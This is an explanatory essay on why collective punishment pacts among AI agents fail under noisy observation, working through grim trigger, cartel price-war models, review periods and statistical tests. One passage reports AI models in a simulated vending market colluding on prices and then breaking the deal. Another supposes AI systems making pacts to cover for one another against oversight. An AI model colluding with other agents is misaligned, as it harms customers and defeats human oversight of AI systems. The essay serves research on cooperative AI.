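# Why collective punishment pacts among AI agents can fail when observation is noisy

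## What a collective punishment pact is

A collective punishment pact is an agreement among agents that interact repeatedly. If any member appears to have broken the terms, every member bears the punishment, which is usually the end of cooperation. The idea comes from game theory, where economists use it to explain how self-interested parties can keep agreements that no court enforces. It matters for AI because agents built on language models have begun to share resources, trade and write rules for one another. If an agent would lose all future cooperation by cheating once, and cares enough about that future, it does not cheat, and nobody has to carry out the punishment. This assumes that the agents can see what the others did. If they see it imperfectly, they may end cooperation when nobody has cheated, or fail to notice when someone has.

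Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five language model agents in charge of a simulated fishing lake. In the most generous version, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 50 units a round indefinitely, or 10 each, and each needs 7 to survive. They wrote laws as short programs, voted on them and lived under them. They most often proposed catch caps, but they also proposed penalties and exile.

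Suppose these agents adopted a blunter law: each takes 10 units, and if anyone takes more, all of them stop holding back. The threat is severe, because five agents fishing without restraint would soon empty the lake. If the agents can see each other's catches, they also punish only when someone has taken too much. But suppose they can see only a count of the stock. If one agent takes 20 units from a full lake of 100 and the other four take 10 each, 40 remain, and these double to 80 by the next count. If everyone takes 10 but the fish breed badly, the remaining 50 multiply by 1.6 instead of 2, and the next count is also 80. The agents can't tell the two cases apart, so under this law they must ruin the fishery in both.

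*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies might soon deploy agents that use or manage shared resources, including communication networks, web services, roads and natural resources. It also describes how, without a pact, agents tend to respond to one agent's over-extraction by taking more themselves, which depletes the resource faster. A collective punishment pact makes that response a declared policy, in the hope that declaring it will deter any agent from over-extracting in the first place.

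### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, puts all such games on one scale, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, where g is the gain from cheating, and the cooperator gets −ℓ. The running example here uses g = 0.5.

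| One agent's payoff in a round | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 1 | −ℓ |
| It defects | 1.5 | 0 |

A larger group can have the same payoffs. Each agent gets 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects, and an agent that defects alone gets 1.5.

If the game is played only once, a self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate. In a repeated game, the same agents play round after round, and each can base its choice on what happened earlier. How much this helps depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. A low δ can mean that an agent is impatient or that the relationship may end. Experimenters use the second meaning. After each round, a random draw decides whether there will be another, and δ is the probability that there will. The draw keeps the agents from knowing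 which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in it, and then they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, notes for an MIT course, compares streams of payoffs by their average discounted payoff, which is the discounted sum multiplied by (1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) puts the sum on the same scale as the payoff from a single round. Cooperation forever is worth 1 and defection forever is worth 0, so a pact that holds for a while and then breaks down is worth something in between.

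The best-known way to sustain cooperation in a repeated game is grim trigger, a rule under which each player cooperates until the first sign of defection and then defects forever. Game theorists usually trace it to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (a supergame is a repeated game). The paper shows that if players are patient enough, the threat of returning permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does.

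In the running example the calculation is short. Suppose that the others follow grim trigger and that everyone observes every action correctly. An agent that keeps cooperating collects 1 in every round, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects collects 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g) = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

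With δ at 0.5, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.5, so the pact deters. With δ at 0.2, cooperating is worth only 1.25, so the agent cheats. Cooperating for a while and cheating later doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. If δ is the chance of another round, then 1/(1 − δ) is also the expected number of rounds, and the pact deters once the agents expect the relationship to last a round and a half on average. This condition is very easy to meet, which explains much of grim trigger's appeal in theory.

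A threat also has to be one that the agents would carry out. Here they would, in the sense that once all the others have switched to defection, an agent that went on cooperating would get −ℓ instead of 0. Each therefore defects out of plain self-interest. (Whether the agents might all agree to forgive and start again is a separate matter, and a serious one.)

The same logic extends from pairs to populations. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language model agents that spread gossip about one another, considers a group in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, and any publicly observed refusal permanently ends all giving. It proves that, with perfect public observation, giving is worthwhile whenever the discount factor is at least c/b. This matches the threshold above, because if two agents help each other at the same time, the gain from cheating on the common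 scale is g = c/(b − c), and g/(1 + g) reduces to c/b. The running example thus corresponds to help that is worth three times what it costs. The number of agents appears in neither formula, so with perfect observation cooperation is no harder to sustain among a thousand agents than between two, but this stops being true when observation is noisy.

Even without noise, the threshold has a weakness, because it assumes that the others are following the pact. Dal Bó and Fréchette also give the condition for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect, which is that δ must be at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). If the exploited party's loss ℓ is 0.5, the requirement in the running example rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An explicit agreement can reduce that doubt, which is one reason to make a pact instead of leaving each agent to guess the others' strategies.

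### False alarms, missed defections and private signals

With perfect observation, the agents lose nothing by using grim trigger, because the threat deters defection and nobody has to carry it out. With noise, the agents react to signals that depend on both actions and chance. In Wolitzky's example, two partners each work or shirk, then both see a single result, good or bad. The result is good with probability p if both work and with a lower probability q if one of them shirks. A bad result is an alarm, a signal that suggests someone defected. If both worked, it is a false alarm, which happens with probability 1 − p when both work. A missed defection occurs when one partner shirks but the result is still good, which happens with probability q when one shirks.

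The lake can produce both errors. A poor breeding season after an honest harvest can cause a false alarm. An exceptional season can hide overfishing. If the 40 units left multiply by 2.5, the count returns to 100 and nobody suspects anything. Missed defections weaken the threat of punishment because a cheat may escape it. False alarms make the agents punish a group that kept its word, and under grim trigger a single one ends cooperation for good. The agents can reduce one risk by changing the count at which they take alarm, but this increases the other.

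Noise can also enter when an agent acts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems, describes two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Unless something guarantees that each robot carries out its program's output, a program may choose to cooperate while its robot defects. In this error of action, the other robot sees correctly what happened and suffers real harm, though no one intended it. In an error of perception, the agent did cooperate but the others misread it. Grim trigger treats both errors the same way. Designers can reduce errors of perception with better sensors and fuller records, but these don't prevent errors of action.

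It also matters who sees the signal. Under public observation, all agents see the same signal, whether or not it is accurate. In Wolitzky's example, firms choose how much to produce and then see a common market price, which also moves with random demand. Under private observation, each agent has its own signal and does not know what the others saw, as when firms set prices in secret and each learns only its own sales. A published count of the fish is public, but the observations would be private if each agent sampled its own corner of the lake. Everyone stops cooperating together after a public alarm and knows why, whereas after a private alarm a single agent stops, and the others may mistake its response for an unprovoked defection. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the far more complex mathematics of the private case to this lack of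 common information.

### What triggers punishment, who bears it and for how long

Every pact must specify what triggers the punishment, who bears it and how long it lasts. Collective grim trigger is extreme in all three respects, since a single alarm leads to permanent punishment of every agent. But each choice can be changed without changing the others. The fishing agents could wait for several low counts before reacting, fine or exclude only a suspect, or return to restrained fishing after ten rounds.

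To punish only the guilty, the agents need evidence about individuals, and a count of the whole fish stock doesn't show who overfished. The choice of whom to punish is important in groups, where the innocent may far outnumber the guilty. It hardly arises in a two-agent game, because an agent that stops cooperating with its only partner hurts them both.

Agents may also find some punishments easier to agree on than others. In Rehm's fishery, 16.9% of all proposals were to exile a member named in the preview shown to voters, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then presented one removal law to voters in different ways. They approved it 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a possible future crisis and the preview named nobody. A collective punishment pact likewise singles out no one and takes effect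 only if something goes wrong later. Language model agents might therefore vote for one more readily than for a targeted penalty, whatever its merits. This is a conjecture, since Rehm's agents were removing members because fish were scarce, not because anyone had cheated.

### Why researchers on cooperative AI discuss such pacts

Clifton's agenda sketches how punishment could be built into AI systems that have to cooperate. Two agents, or the people responsible for them, first bargain over a joint objective and adopt the policies that serve it best. They then need a "switching rule" for detecting defection and a punishment policy to switch to. The simplest switching rule reacts when the other agent visibly departs from the agreed policy. Another reacts when an agent's own rewards fall too far below what cooperation should have yielded, and a third uses a trained model to estimate the probability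 that the other agent is cooperating. The last two are statistical tests, so they will sometimes be wrong.

Clifton describes grim trigger as intuitively an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation and suggests training agents to use more forgiving punishments. These would be closer to tit for tat, in which an agent defects after the other defects and returns to cooperation when the other does. Clifton leaves open how cooperation deteriorates as agents become less able to observe one another, and how to extend the framework beyond two players.

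These pacts are also of interest because AI agents could make more believable threats than people do. People who threaten to end a relationship often relent, and their partners know it. AI agents might be able to bind themselves, for instance by letting others read the code that will decide their actions. But an agent that cannot go back on its threat also cannot reconsider when the alarm turns out to be false.

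The same arithmetic applies when the conduct a pact protects is harmful. If "cooperate" means "charge the agreed high price", the threshold determines when a cartel's members will stick to that price. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs had three AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other. The models began to coordinate prices, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. A credible threat of a price war might have kept it to that minimum, but customers would have paid more. Hammond and colleagues also describe a danger closer to AI safety, which is that several methods for keeping AI systems in check, such as having one system help oversee another, rely on those systems not cooperating with each other. If the systems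 made a pact to cover for one another, people would have good reason to want false alarms to break it.

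## When a pact deters defection and what false alarms cost

To work out how much agents lose to false alarms, suppose that observation is public. After each round, an alarm sounds with probability p if everyone cooperated and with a higher probability q if one agent defected. The payoffs are those of the running example, and g is the gain from cheating.

The severity of the punishment should also be adjustable. After an alarm, the agents make a shared random draw that ends cooperation permanently with probability φ and otherwise lets it continue as if nothing had happened. Setting φ = 1 gives grim trigger, and φ = 0 means no punishment. People would rarely write a lottery into an agreement, but it reduces severity to a single number, and a pause of fixed length has the same effect.

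### The value of the pact and the condition for deterrence

Take an agent in a group that is still cooperating and in which nobody cheats. It gets 1 in the current round, which has a weight of 1 − δ in the average discounted payoff. With probability φp a false alarm then ends cooperation, and the agent gets 0 in every later round. Otherwise it starts the next round in the same position as before. If V is the value of the pact, then

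V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − φp)V,

which rearranges to

V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − φp)).

Now suppose the agent defects once. It gains g in this round, which is worth (1 − δ)g on the same scale. The probability of an alarm rises from p to q, so the probability that cooperation ends rises by φ(q − p). If it ends, the agent loses V from the next round on. The pact therefore deters when

(1 − δ)g ≤ δφ(q − p)V.

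As before, the comparison is the same in every round, so checking one defection is enough. With perfect observation (p = 0 and q = 1) and φ = 1, the value is 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier threshold, δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Severity affects the condition in two ways. A higher φ makes a cheat more likely to lose future cooperation, but it also lowers V, which is what the pact threatens to take away, because honest agents lose future cooperation more often too.

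### Permanent and short punishments compared

Suppose g is still 0.5, with δ = 0.99, p = 0.02 and q = 0.6. An honest group then sets off an alarm in one round out of fifty, and cheating sets one off 60% of the time.

Under grim trigger the value is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34. The pact deters cheating by a wide margin, because an agent that cheats gains 0.005 and loses an expected 0.19, more than 38 times as much. But the first false alarm comes after 50 rounds on average, and cooperation never resumes after that. If δ is the chance of another round, these agents can expect to play 100 rounds together and cooperate in only about 34 of them.

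To find the mildest punishment that still deters, put the formula for V into the deterrence condition and solve for φ:

φ ≥ (1 − δ)g/(δ(q − (1 + g)p)) = 0.005/0.564 ≈ 0.0089.

Ending cooperation after about one alarm in 113 is therefore enough to deter defection. An honest group then cooperates for more than 5,000 rounds on average, unless the relationship ends for some other reason first, and the pact is worth about 0.98.

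The agents can get almost the same result without a lottery by defecting for T rounds after an alarm, ignoring any alarms during that pause, and then cooperating again. Each agent then loses T rounds of cooperation instead of risking the loss of all future cooperation. In the formulas, the pause is equivalent to a lottery with φ = 1 − δᵀ. A one-round pause corresponds to φ = 0.01, which is slightly above the minimum needed to deter defection, and its value is also about 0.98.

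| What follows an alarm | Value of the pact | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent end with probability 0.0089 | 0.983 | 0.50 |
| Pause of 1 round | 0.981 | 0.56 |
| Pause of 2 rounds | 0.962 | 1.10 |
| Pause of 10 rounds | 0.841 | 4.6 |
| Pause of 50 rounds | 0.561 | 12.7 |
| Permanent end every time (grim trigger) | 0.336 | 19.3 |

Grim trigger loses 0.66 of the value of full cooperation. Some loss is unavoidable because a pact must punish to deter defection, but the mildest pact that deters defection loses only 0.017. Nearly all of grim trigger's loss therefore comes from punishing far more than is needed to offset the temptation to defect.

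The waste grows with patience. At δ = 0.9 grim trigger is worth 0.85 in this example, at 0.99 it is worth 0.34, and at 0.999 only 0.05. To see why, rewrite its value as

V = 1/(1 + pδ/(1 − δ)).

Here δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further rounds the agents expect, so pδ/(1 − δ) is the number of false alarms they would expect in those rounds if they kept cooperating. In the example that number is about 2, and the value is about 1/3. Patient agents are the easiest to deter, but they also lose the most when a single false alarm triggers permanent punishment.

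### The loss that patience does not remove

Even the best of these pacts falls short of full cooperation, and the shortfall is easiest to understand if the penalty is measured in rounds of cooperation lost. Let an alarm cost each agent the equivalent of L rounds. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by q − p, so deterrence requires (q − p)L ≥ g. In the example L must be at least 0.5/0.58, or 0.86 of a round. Honest agents pay the same penalty with probability p in every round, which comes to 0.02 × 0.86, or 0.017 a round. With L as small as possible, the value of the pact is

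V = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(q/p − 1).

The discount factor δ has dropped out, but it still determines whether the agents can make the threat at all, since they must value the future enough that losing cooperation outweighs the gain from defecting. With these numbers, they need a δ of at least 0.47, compared with 1/3 under perfect observation. Above that level, more patient agents can use a smaller φ, but the penalty must stay at 0.86 of a round and false alarms occur at the same rate.

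A cleverer pact could not do better, as long as all the agents share the same fate and respond to each round's alarm as it comes. Let V now be the highest value that any such pact can reach. After a round without an alarm, the agents can expect at most V, so the pact can't reward them for avoiding one. It can only make an alarm worse for them by punishing them after it, which means that honest agents are also punished when an alarm is false.

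Economists usually credit this bound to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991). *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* compares a lower interest rate (which makes agents more patient), more frequent decisions, and faster reports, which all have the same effect when observation is perfect. When observation is imperfect, a lower interest rate always widens the possibilities for cooperation, but more frequent decisions and faster reports always narrow them if the interest rate is small. A delay can help because it lets agents judge several signals together, which can make the evidence more reliable.

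The formula depends on the quality of the evidence only through the likelihood ratio q/p, which is 30 in the example. If the ratio falls to 10, the best value is 0.94. At 3 it is 0.75, at 2 it is 0.5, and at 1.5, which is 1 + g, it is zero. The condition for φ has the same limit because its denominator contains q − (1 + g)p. Once this term is zero or negative, no probability of ending cooperation is high enough to deter defection. If q is still 0.6 but p is 0.4, honest agents under grim trigger expect cooperation to end within two or three rounds, so they have little reason to give up 0.5 today to protect what remains. A punishment worse than mutual defection could still deter them from defecting, but they would do no better on average than if they had never made the pact.

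Agents can raise the likelihood ratio by collecting more evidence before they react. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study rules of this kind in *Test-then-Punish*, where permanent punishment begins only after a statistical test has found enough evidence. The ratio tends to fall in large groups, which is one reason Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, find collective incentives practically useless there.

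Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a loss of this sort in a model where agents choose how hard to work, not just whether to cooperate. Two partners share the proceeds of an enterprise that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals their total effort, capped at 1. Each partner's cost rises with the square of their own effort, and neither can see how hard the other worked. In the paper's example, each partner gets about 0.27 if they play once and pursue their own interest, and about 0.36 if both choose the efficient effort. Radner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of the repeated game gives them more than 0.30 on average, for any discount factor below 1. On the scale used here, this is a little over a third of the available gain.

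The partners can reach 0.30 if each puts in 0.5, which makes success certain, and both return for good to the lower effort of the one-shot game after the first failure. This is a grim trigger strategy, but honest partners never trigger the punishment because they never fail. They do work harder than is efficient. At the efficient effort, about 0.36 each, the enterprise would still fail more than a quarter of the time, and every failure would be a false alarm.

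If the partners did not discount the future at all, they could achieve full efficiency, so efficiency jumps when patience goes from extreme to complete. Radner and colleagues trace the loss to the fact that both partners are hard to observe, so each must do better after a success than after a failure. If only one were hard to observe, as when an employer cannot see a worker's effort, the other could pay the reward after a success and take it back after a failure, without any loss. When both must be rewarded at once, no one is left to fund the rewards. The loss can also disappear when the signals show which agent probably defected, since the group can then move benefits from the suspect to the others instead of destroying them.

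### Price wars that nobody provoked

If a pact deters all defection, every alarm is false. The agents can work this out, so it is hard to see why they should carry out the punishment.

The classic answer comes from the theory of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. As in Wolitzky's example, the firms see only a common market price, so a low price may mean weak demand or a firm that produced too much. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms switch for a fixed number of periods to Cournot output, the quantity each would produce if it considered only its own profit in the current period. Then they return to the restricted output, regardless of prices in the meantime.

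The agreement holds if no firm gains by overproducing. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more now but raises the chance that the price falls below the trigger and everyone's profits drop. In equilibrium, the gain equals the expected loss from this added risk. Green and Porter's expression for a firm's expected profit has the same form as the formula for V, with the profit from Cournot output in place of 0 and the probability of a low price in place of p.

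In one example with plausible numbers, a trade association publishes the price every week. Even if all the firms comply, there is a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger and sets off a ten-week price war. The industry therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, although no firm has ever broken the agreement. In the model, these price wars help hold the cartel together, but an outsider might take them as signs that it keeps collapsing and conclude that regulators need not intervene. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted this description.

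The firms in the model know that the price fell because demand was weak, but they take part in the price war anyway. As with grim trigger, no firm gains by holding back while the others take part. And if the firms agreed to overlook low prices caused by weak demand, they would overlook every low price, because weak demand causes all of them in a cartel that works. Each firm could then overproduce without any risk, and the agreement would collapse. The same applies to agents that pause for one round after an alarm. If they skipped the pause whenever they were sure that nobody had cheated, they would always skip it, and an agent that cheated would gain 0.5 and lose nothing.

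A simpler version of the model shows that deterrence does not require the price war to last any longer than this. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, presents this version, in which two firms sell the same product. Demand sometimes vanishes for a period, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If the firms never punished such periods, each would undercut the other and blame the lost sales on bad luck. The firms do best by charging the monopoly price and making price wars just long enough to deter undercutting.

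Suppose that demand vanishes in one period out of ten and that δ is 0.9. Applying their formulas shows that a two-period price war is enough to deter cheating. Each firm then earns about 85% of what it would if both could keep to the monopoly price without any price wars. With permanent price wars it would earn 53%, and cheating would be deterred no more effectively. If demand vanishes in three periods out of ten, the war must last four periods and the firms earn only 52%, but a permanent war would leave them 27%. If demand vanishes more than half the time, even a permanent war cannot sustain the agreement.

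A false alarm can trigger punishment even in a well-designed pact. If one round without cooperation is the least punishment that deters defection, the group can't avoid the loss from that round and still deter defectors. But if it stops cooperating forever when one round would be enough, all the losses after the first round are unnecessary.

The group can also reduce the loss by asking less of its members. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, works out the best trigger price and length of punishment for a cartel like this one, and finds that the firms should generally produce more than the quantity that would maximise their joint profits in a single period. They give up some profit in normal times, but each firm then has less to gain by cheating, so punishments can be rarer or shorter. When demand is noisier, the best agreement is at least as far from full collusion,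 and possibly further.

### When severity is worth its cost

Mild punishments do better in the comparison so far because the agents are patient, the temptation to defect is modest, and everyone knows how large it is. If any of these conditions changes, a harsher pact can be better.

Impatient agents need severe punishments because they care little about a short pause in future cooperation. At δ = 0.5, the mildest lottery that deters in the running example ends cooperation after 88% of alarms. Grim trigger ends it after every alarm and is worth 0.980 instead of 0.983. Below the minimum δ of 0.47, even a permanent end to cooperation deters nobody, and the agents would need a punishment that hurts more than mutual defection. Cartels sometimes have such a punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues mention price wars that temporarily push profits below their normal competitive level, which allow firms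 to sustain higher prices than a simple return to competition would. But regulation or the need to stay profitable can limit how severely firms can punish each other, and *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint* examines how such a limit affects how patient firms must be to collude.

A large temptation also requires a heavy penalty. If g were 15 instead of 0.5, the shortest pause that deters defection at δ = 0.99 would be 78 rounds. The agents would lose more than half the value of cooperation, but a shorter pause would give them no protection against defection.

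Perhaps more often, the designers of a pact do not know how large the temptation, g, will be. A one-round pause works if g is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.6. A two-round pause deters temptations almost twice as large and lowers the pact's value by less than 0.02, so it looks like a worthwhile precaution. Whether an even longer pause is worthwhile depends on how likely larger temptations are. Suppose a pact that fails to deter is worth 0. A ten-round pause is then better than a one-round pause if the chance that g lies between 0.56 and 4.6 is more than about one in seven. Grim trigger, or permanent punishment, is better than the ten-round pause only if the chance that g lies between 4.6 and 19.3 is about 60% or more. Uncertainty about the temptation is therefore a good reason to include a margin of safety, but only a very pessimistic designer should choose permanent punishment.

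False alarms do little damage if they are rare enough. With p at 0.0001 and δ still at 0.99, grim trigger is worth 0.99, and its simplicity may justify the remaining loss. But what counts as rare depends on how many rounds the agents expect to play. If δ rises to 0.9999, and the agents expect 10,000 rounds, the same error rate halves the value of the pact. Software agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day would need far more reliable alarms than firms that meet once a month.

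Cartel theory also contains an argument for severity that seems to contradict the advice to keep price wars short. Pearce's 1992 survey, quoted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), reports Porter's finding that the best price war is often permanent. The results differ because Porter's cartel chooses the trigger price as well as the length of the war. A harsher punishment lets it set the trigger lower and react only to prices that would be very unlikely if everyone had complied. In the two-firm model, only the length of the war can vary, because the alarm is fixed by whether a firm sells something or nothing.

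*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) considers all equilibria in which the firms behave alike, not only trigger strategies. It shows that a cartel can do as well as possible with only two levels of output and a rule that chooses between them by dividing prices into two regions. Pearce explains that after each period of the best equilibrium, the firms either restart it or begin the worst one. Punishing more often but less severely would generally be less efficient, because a wider range of prices would trigger punishment, and that range distinguishes less well between honest and dishonest behaviour.

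Suppose that some alarms in the running example are much more serious than others, such as one for an extremely low fish count. A serious alarm sounds with probability 0.001 if everyone cooperates and 0.1 if someone defects, so its likelihood ratio is 100 instead of 30. If the agents ignore all other alarms, defection usually goes unpunished, so a one-round pause in cooperation no longer deters it and the pause has to last six rounds. Yet the pact is now worth 0.994, compared with 0.981 when every alarm triggers a one-round pause, because honest agents rarely have to stop cooperating. If only serious alarms triggered punishment but each ended cooperation permanently, the pact would still be worth 0.91.

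## Waiting for more evidence before punishing

Agents can improve a pact by counting alarms, even if all alarms are equally serious and there are no weak ones to ignore. One alarm in ten rounds is not unusual in an honest group, but several suggest that someone is cheating. A rule of punishing only after several alarms is called a tolerant trigger. If the agents count alarms over a fixed block of rounds and decide at the end whether to punish, the block is called a review period.

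### Two alarms in ten rounds

This example uses the same numbers as before: δ = 0.99, g = 0.5, and an alarm in 2% of honest rounds and 60% of rounds in which one agent defects. The agents divide play into blocks of ten rounds and count the alarms at the end of each block. If there were two or more, they permanently stop cooperating. Otherwise, they reset the count and start a new block.

An honest block contains at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. It contains two or more with probability

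1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.016.

Tolerating a single alarm therefore reduces the chance of a false punishment from 18% to 1.6% per block. The group still catches an agent that defects in all ten rounds 99.8% of the time, since the probability that such an agent sets off fewer than two alarms is 0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or 0.0017.

If everyone cooperates, the value of the pact is

V = (1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ¹⁰(1 − 0.016)) ≈ 0.87,

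compared with 0.34 for grim trigger. The first false punishment comes after about 620 rounds on average instead of 50. But the agents would not in fact cooperate in every round if they could watch the tally.

### The free defection at the end of a block

Suppose the agents reach the last round of a block without an alarm, as they do in 83% of honest blocks. An agent can then defect without risking punishment, because even if it sets off an alarm, the tally only rises to one before the group resets it. Every agent can work this out, so they all defect.

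The problem then spreads to the ninth round. If everyone were going to cooperate in the tenth, an agent with a clean tally that cheated in the ninth would lose an expected 0.99 of a round, about twice its gain of 0.5. But an alarm in the ninth round now has a benefit, because one alarm on the tally gives everyone a reason to cooperate in the tenth. This reduces the expected loss from cheating to about 0.33 of a round, which is less than the gain, so the agents defect in the ninth round as well. How much further back the defection spreads depends on how often alarms sound when everyone defects.

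After a first alarm, the deterrent is far stronger than necessary, because an agent that then cheats in the last round can expect to lose more than 40 rounds of cooperation. When the tally is public, nearly all the deterrence is in the rounds after an alarm, and there is none in the last round of a block without alarms.

### Hiding the tally

Suppose instead that a monitor collects the alarms and announces the count only when the block ends. An agent considering cheating no longer knows whether an alarm has already sounded. An alarm in the round when it cheats changes the result only if exactly one of the other nine rounds also produces an alarm, which has a probability of 15%. One defection therefore raises the chance of a failed review by 0.58 × 0.15, from 1.6% to 10.5%, whichever round the agent chooses.

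An agent that fails a review loses all future cooperation, worth about 87 rounds at the start of the next block. Even cheating in the first round, when the punishment is furthest away, gains the agent only half a round and loses it an expected seven. Cheating in all ten rounds would gain at most five, which is less than the expected loss from cheating once, so no plan for cheating within the block is worthwhile.

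This effect explains the finding by Abreu and colleagues that slower reports can help cooperation. While the agents don't know the tally, a single threatened punishment deters defection in every round of the block, which leaves room to soften that punishment. If the agents pause cooperation for seven rounds after a failed review instead of ending it, the pact still deters defection and is worth 0.990, above the limit of 0.983 for collective pacts that respond to each alarm as it comes.

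The number of alarms the agents should tolerate depends on how large a punishment they can threaten. The table gives the smallest punishment that deters every cheating plan when the tally is hidden. Punishments are measured in rounds of cooperation lost, counting from the start of the next block.

| Alarms in ten rounds that trigger punishment | Honest blocks punished | Rounds the punishment must cost | Value of the pact |
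|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 6.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 or more | 1.6% | 6.2 | 0.990 |
| 3 or more | 0.09% | 76 | 0.994 |
| 4 or more | 0.003% | 1,600 | Does not deter |

The one-alarm rule does badly because an agent that has cheated once has probably failed the review already and may as well cheat for the rest of the block. The punishment must therefore outweigh the gain from ten defections. Under a three-alarm rule, a single defection rarely changes the result of the review, so the punishment has to be more than ten times as large as under the two-alarm rule. The pact is worth only slightly more, and the designers would need to be confident about g. A four-alarm rule would require a punishment of 1,600 rounds, but agents with this δ expect to play only about 100, so they can't threaten one that long.

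### What a hidden tally demands of the monitor

It may be difficult to show the monitor the signals while hiding them from the agents. In the fishery, the agents would have to fish for ten rounds without learning how many fish were left. Someone else would have to count the fish for them, and real overfishing could continue until the block ended. The agents' own payoffs can also reveal the tally, for example if an agent's income collapses when someone else cheats.

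It is just as important that the monitor keep the alarm count secret until the block ends. If the agents learn that the second alarm sounded in round three, they know that cooperation is about to end and have no reason to cooperate for the remaining seven rounds. The monitor must also report the count truthfully, even when it is almost certain that the group was honest, for the same reason that a cartel's firms must go through with price wars that nobody provoked. Publishing the underlying signals at the end of each block would let the agents check the count.

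Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the monitor can commit itself. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-recursive dynamic incentives*, compare arrangements in which only such a monitor sees the signals with those in which everyone does. Secrecy makes more outcomes possible, but they find that the gain is small for patient parties if the signals can distinguish one party's deviation from another's. A single alarm for the whole group can't make that distinction, so secrecy is likely to matter more for a collective punishment pact than for an agreement with evidence about each member.

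If no one can keep the tally secret, the agents can make the end of the block unpredictable. Suppose that everyone sees the tally, a shared random draw clears it after one round in ten on average, and cooperation ends permanently if a second alarm sounds before the tally is cleared. The agents then never know which round is the last. An agent that cheats when the tally is clean loses, in expectation, about eleven times what it gains. The pact is worth 0.80, which is less than 0.87 because some blocks last much longer than ten rounds and give false alarms more time to accumulate. But the agents need only a lottery they all trust, and no one has to keep the tally secret.

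### Testing each player's conduct

Counting alarms is a simple statistical test. *Test-then-Punish*, by Capitaine and colleagues, uses more formal tests in a setting where the noise arises because players agree to randomise. Five agents might agree, for example, that each will choose at random between a fast server and a slow one, using each half the time. Everyone sees correctly which server each agent used, but nobody sees the probabilities behind the choice. An agent that uses the fast server four times in a row may be cheating or may have been lucky. If the agents had agreed on a definite action instead, one observation would show whether an agent had complied. Because the paper assumes that agents observe actions correctly, its results don't directly cover signals that misreport what an agent did.

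For each player, the others test the null hypothesis that the player is following the agreed probabilities. They cooperate until they can reject this hypothesis for one player, and then all switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so everyone bears the punishment. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping programmes that test whether an athlete's biological measurements fit natural variation over time, but sanction only that athlete.

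An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every round, will eventually reject the hypothesis for an honest player. The first version of the strategy instead uses an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of ever making this error. The test uses an e-process, a running score of the evidence against a player that starts at 1. After each round, the others multiply the player's score by the frequency with which the player has chosen the action they just took (slightly smoothed, so that it is never zero) and divide it by the agreed probability of that action.

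If the player is honest, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. With N players, the group sets the limit for each at N/γ, which keeps the total risk of a false punishment to at most γ. For five agents and a 5% risk, the limit is 100. An agent that has used the fast server in 24 of 30 rounds has a score of 58. At 28 of 35 rounds the score is 142, so by then the group has stopped cooperating.

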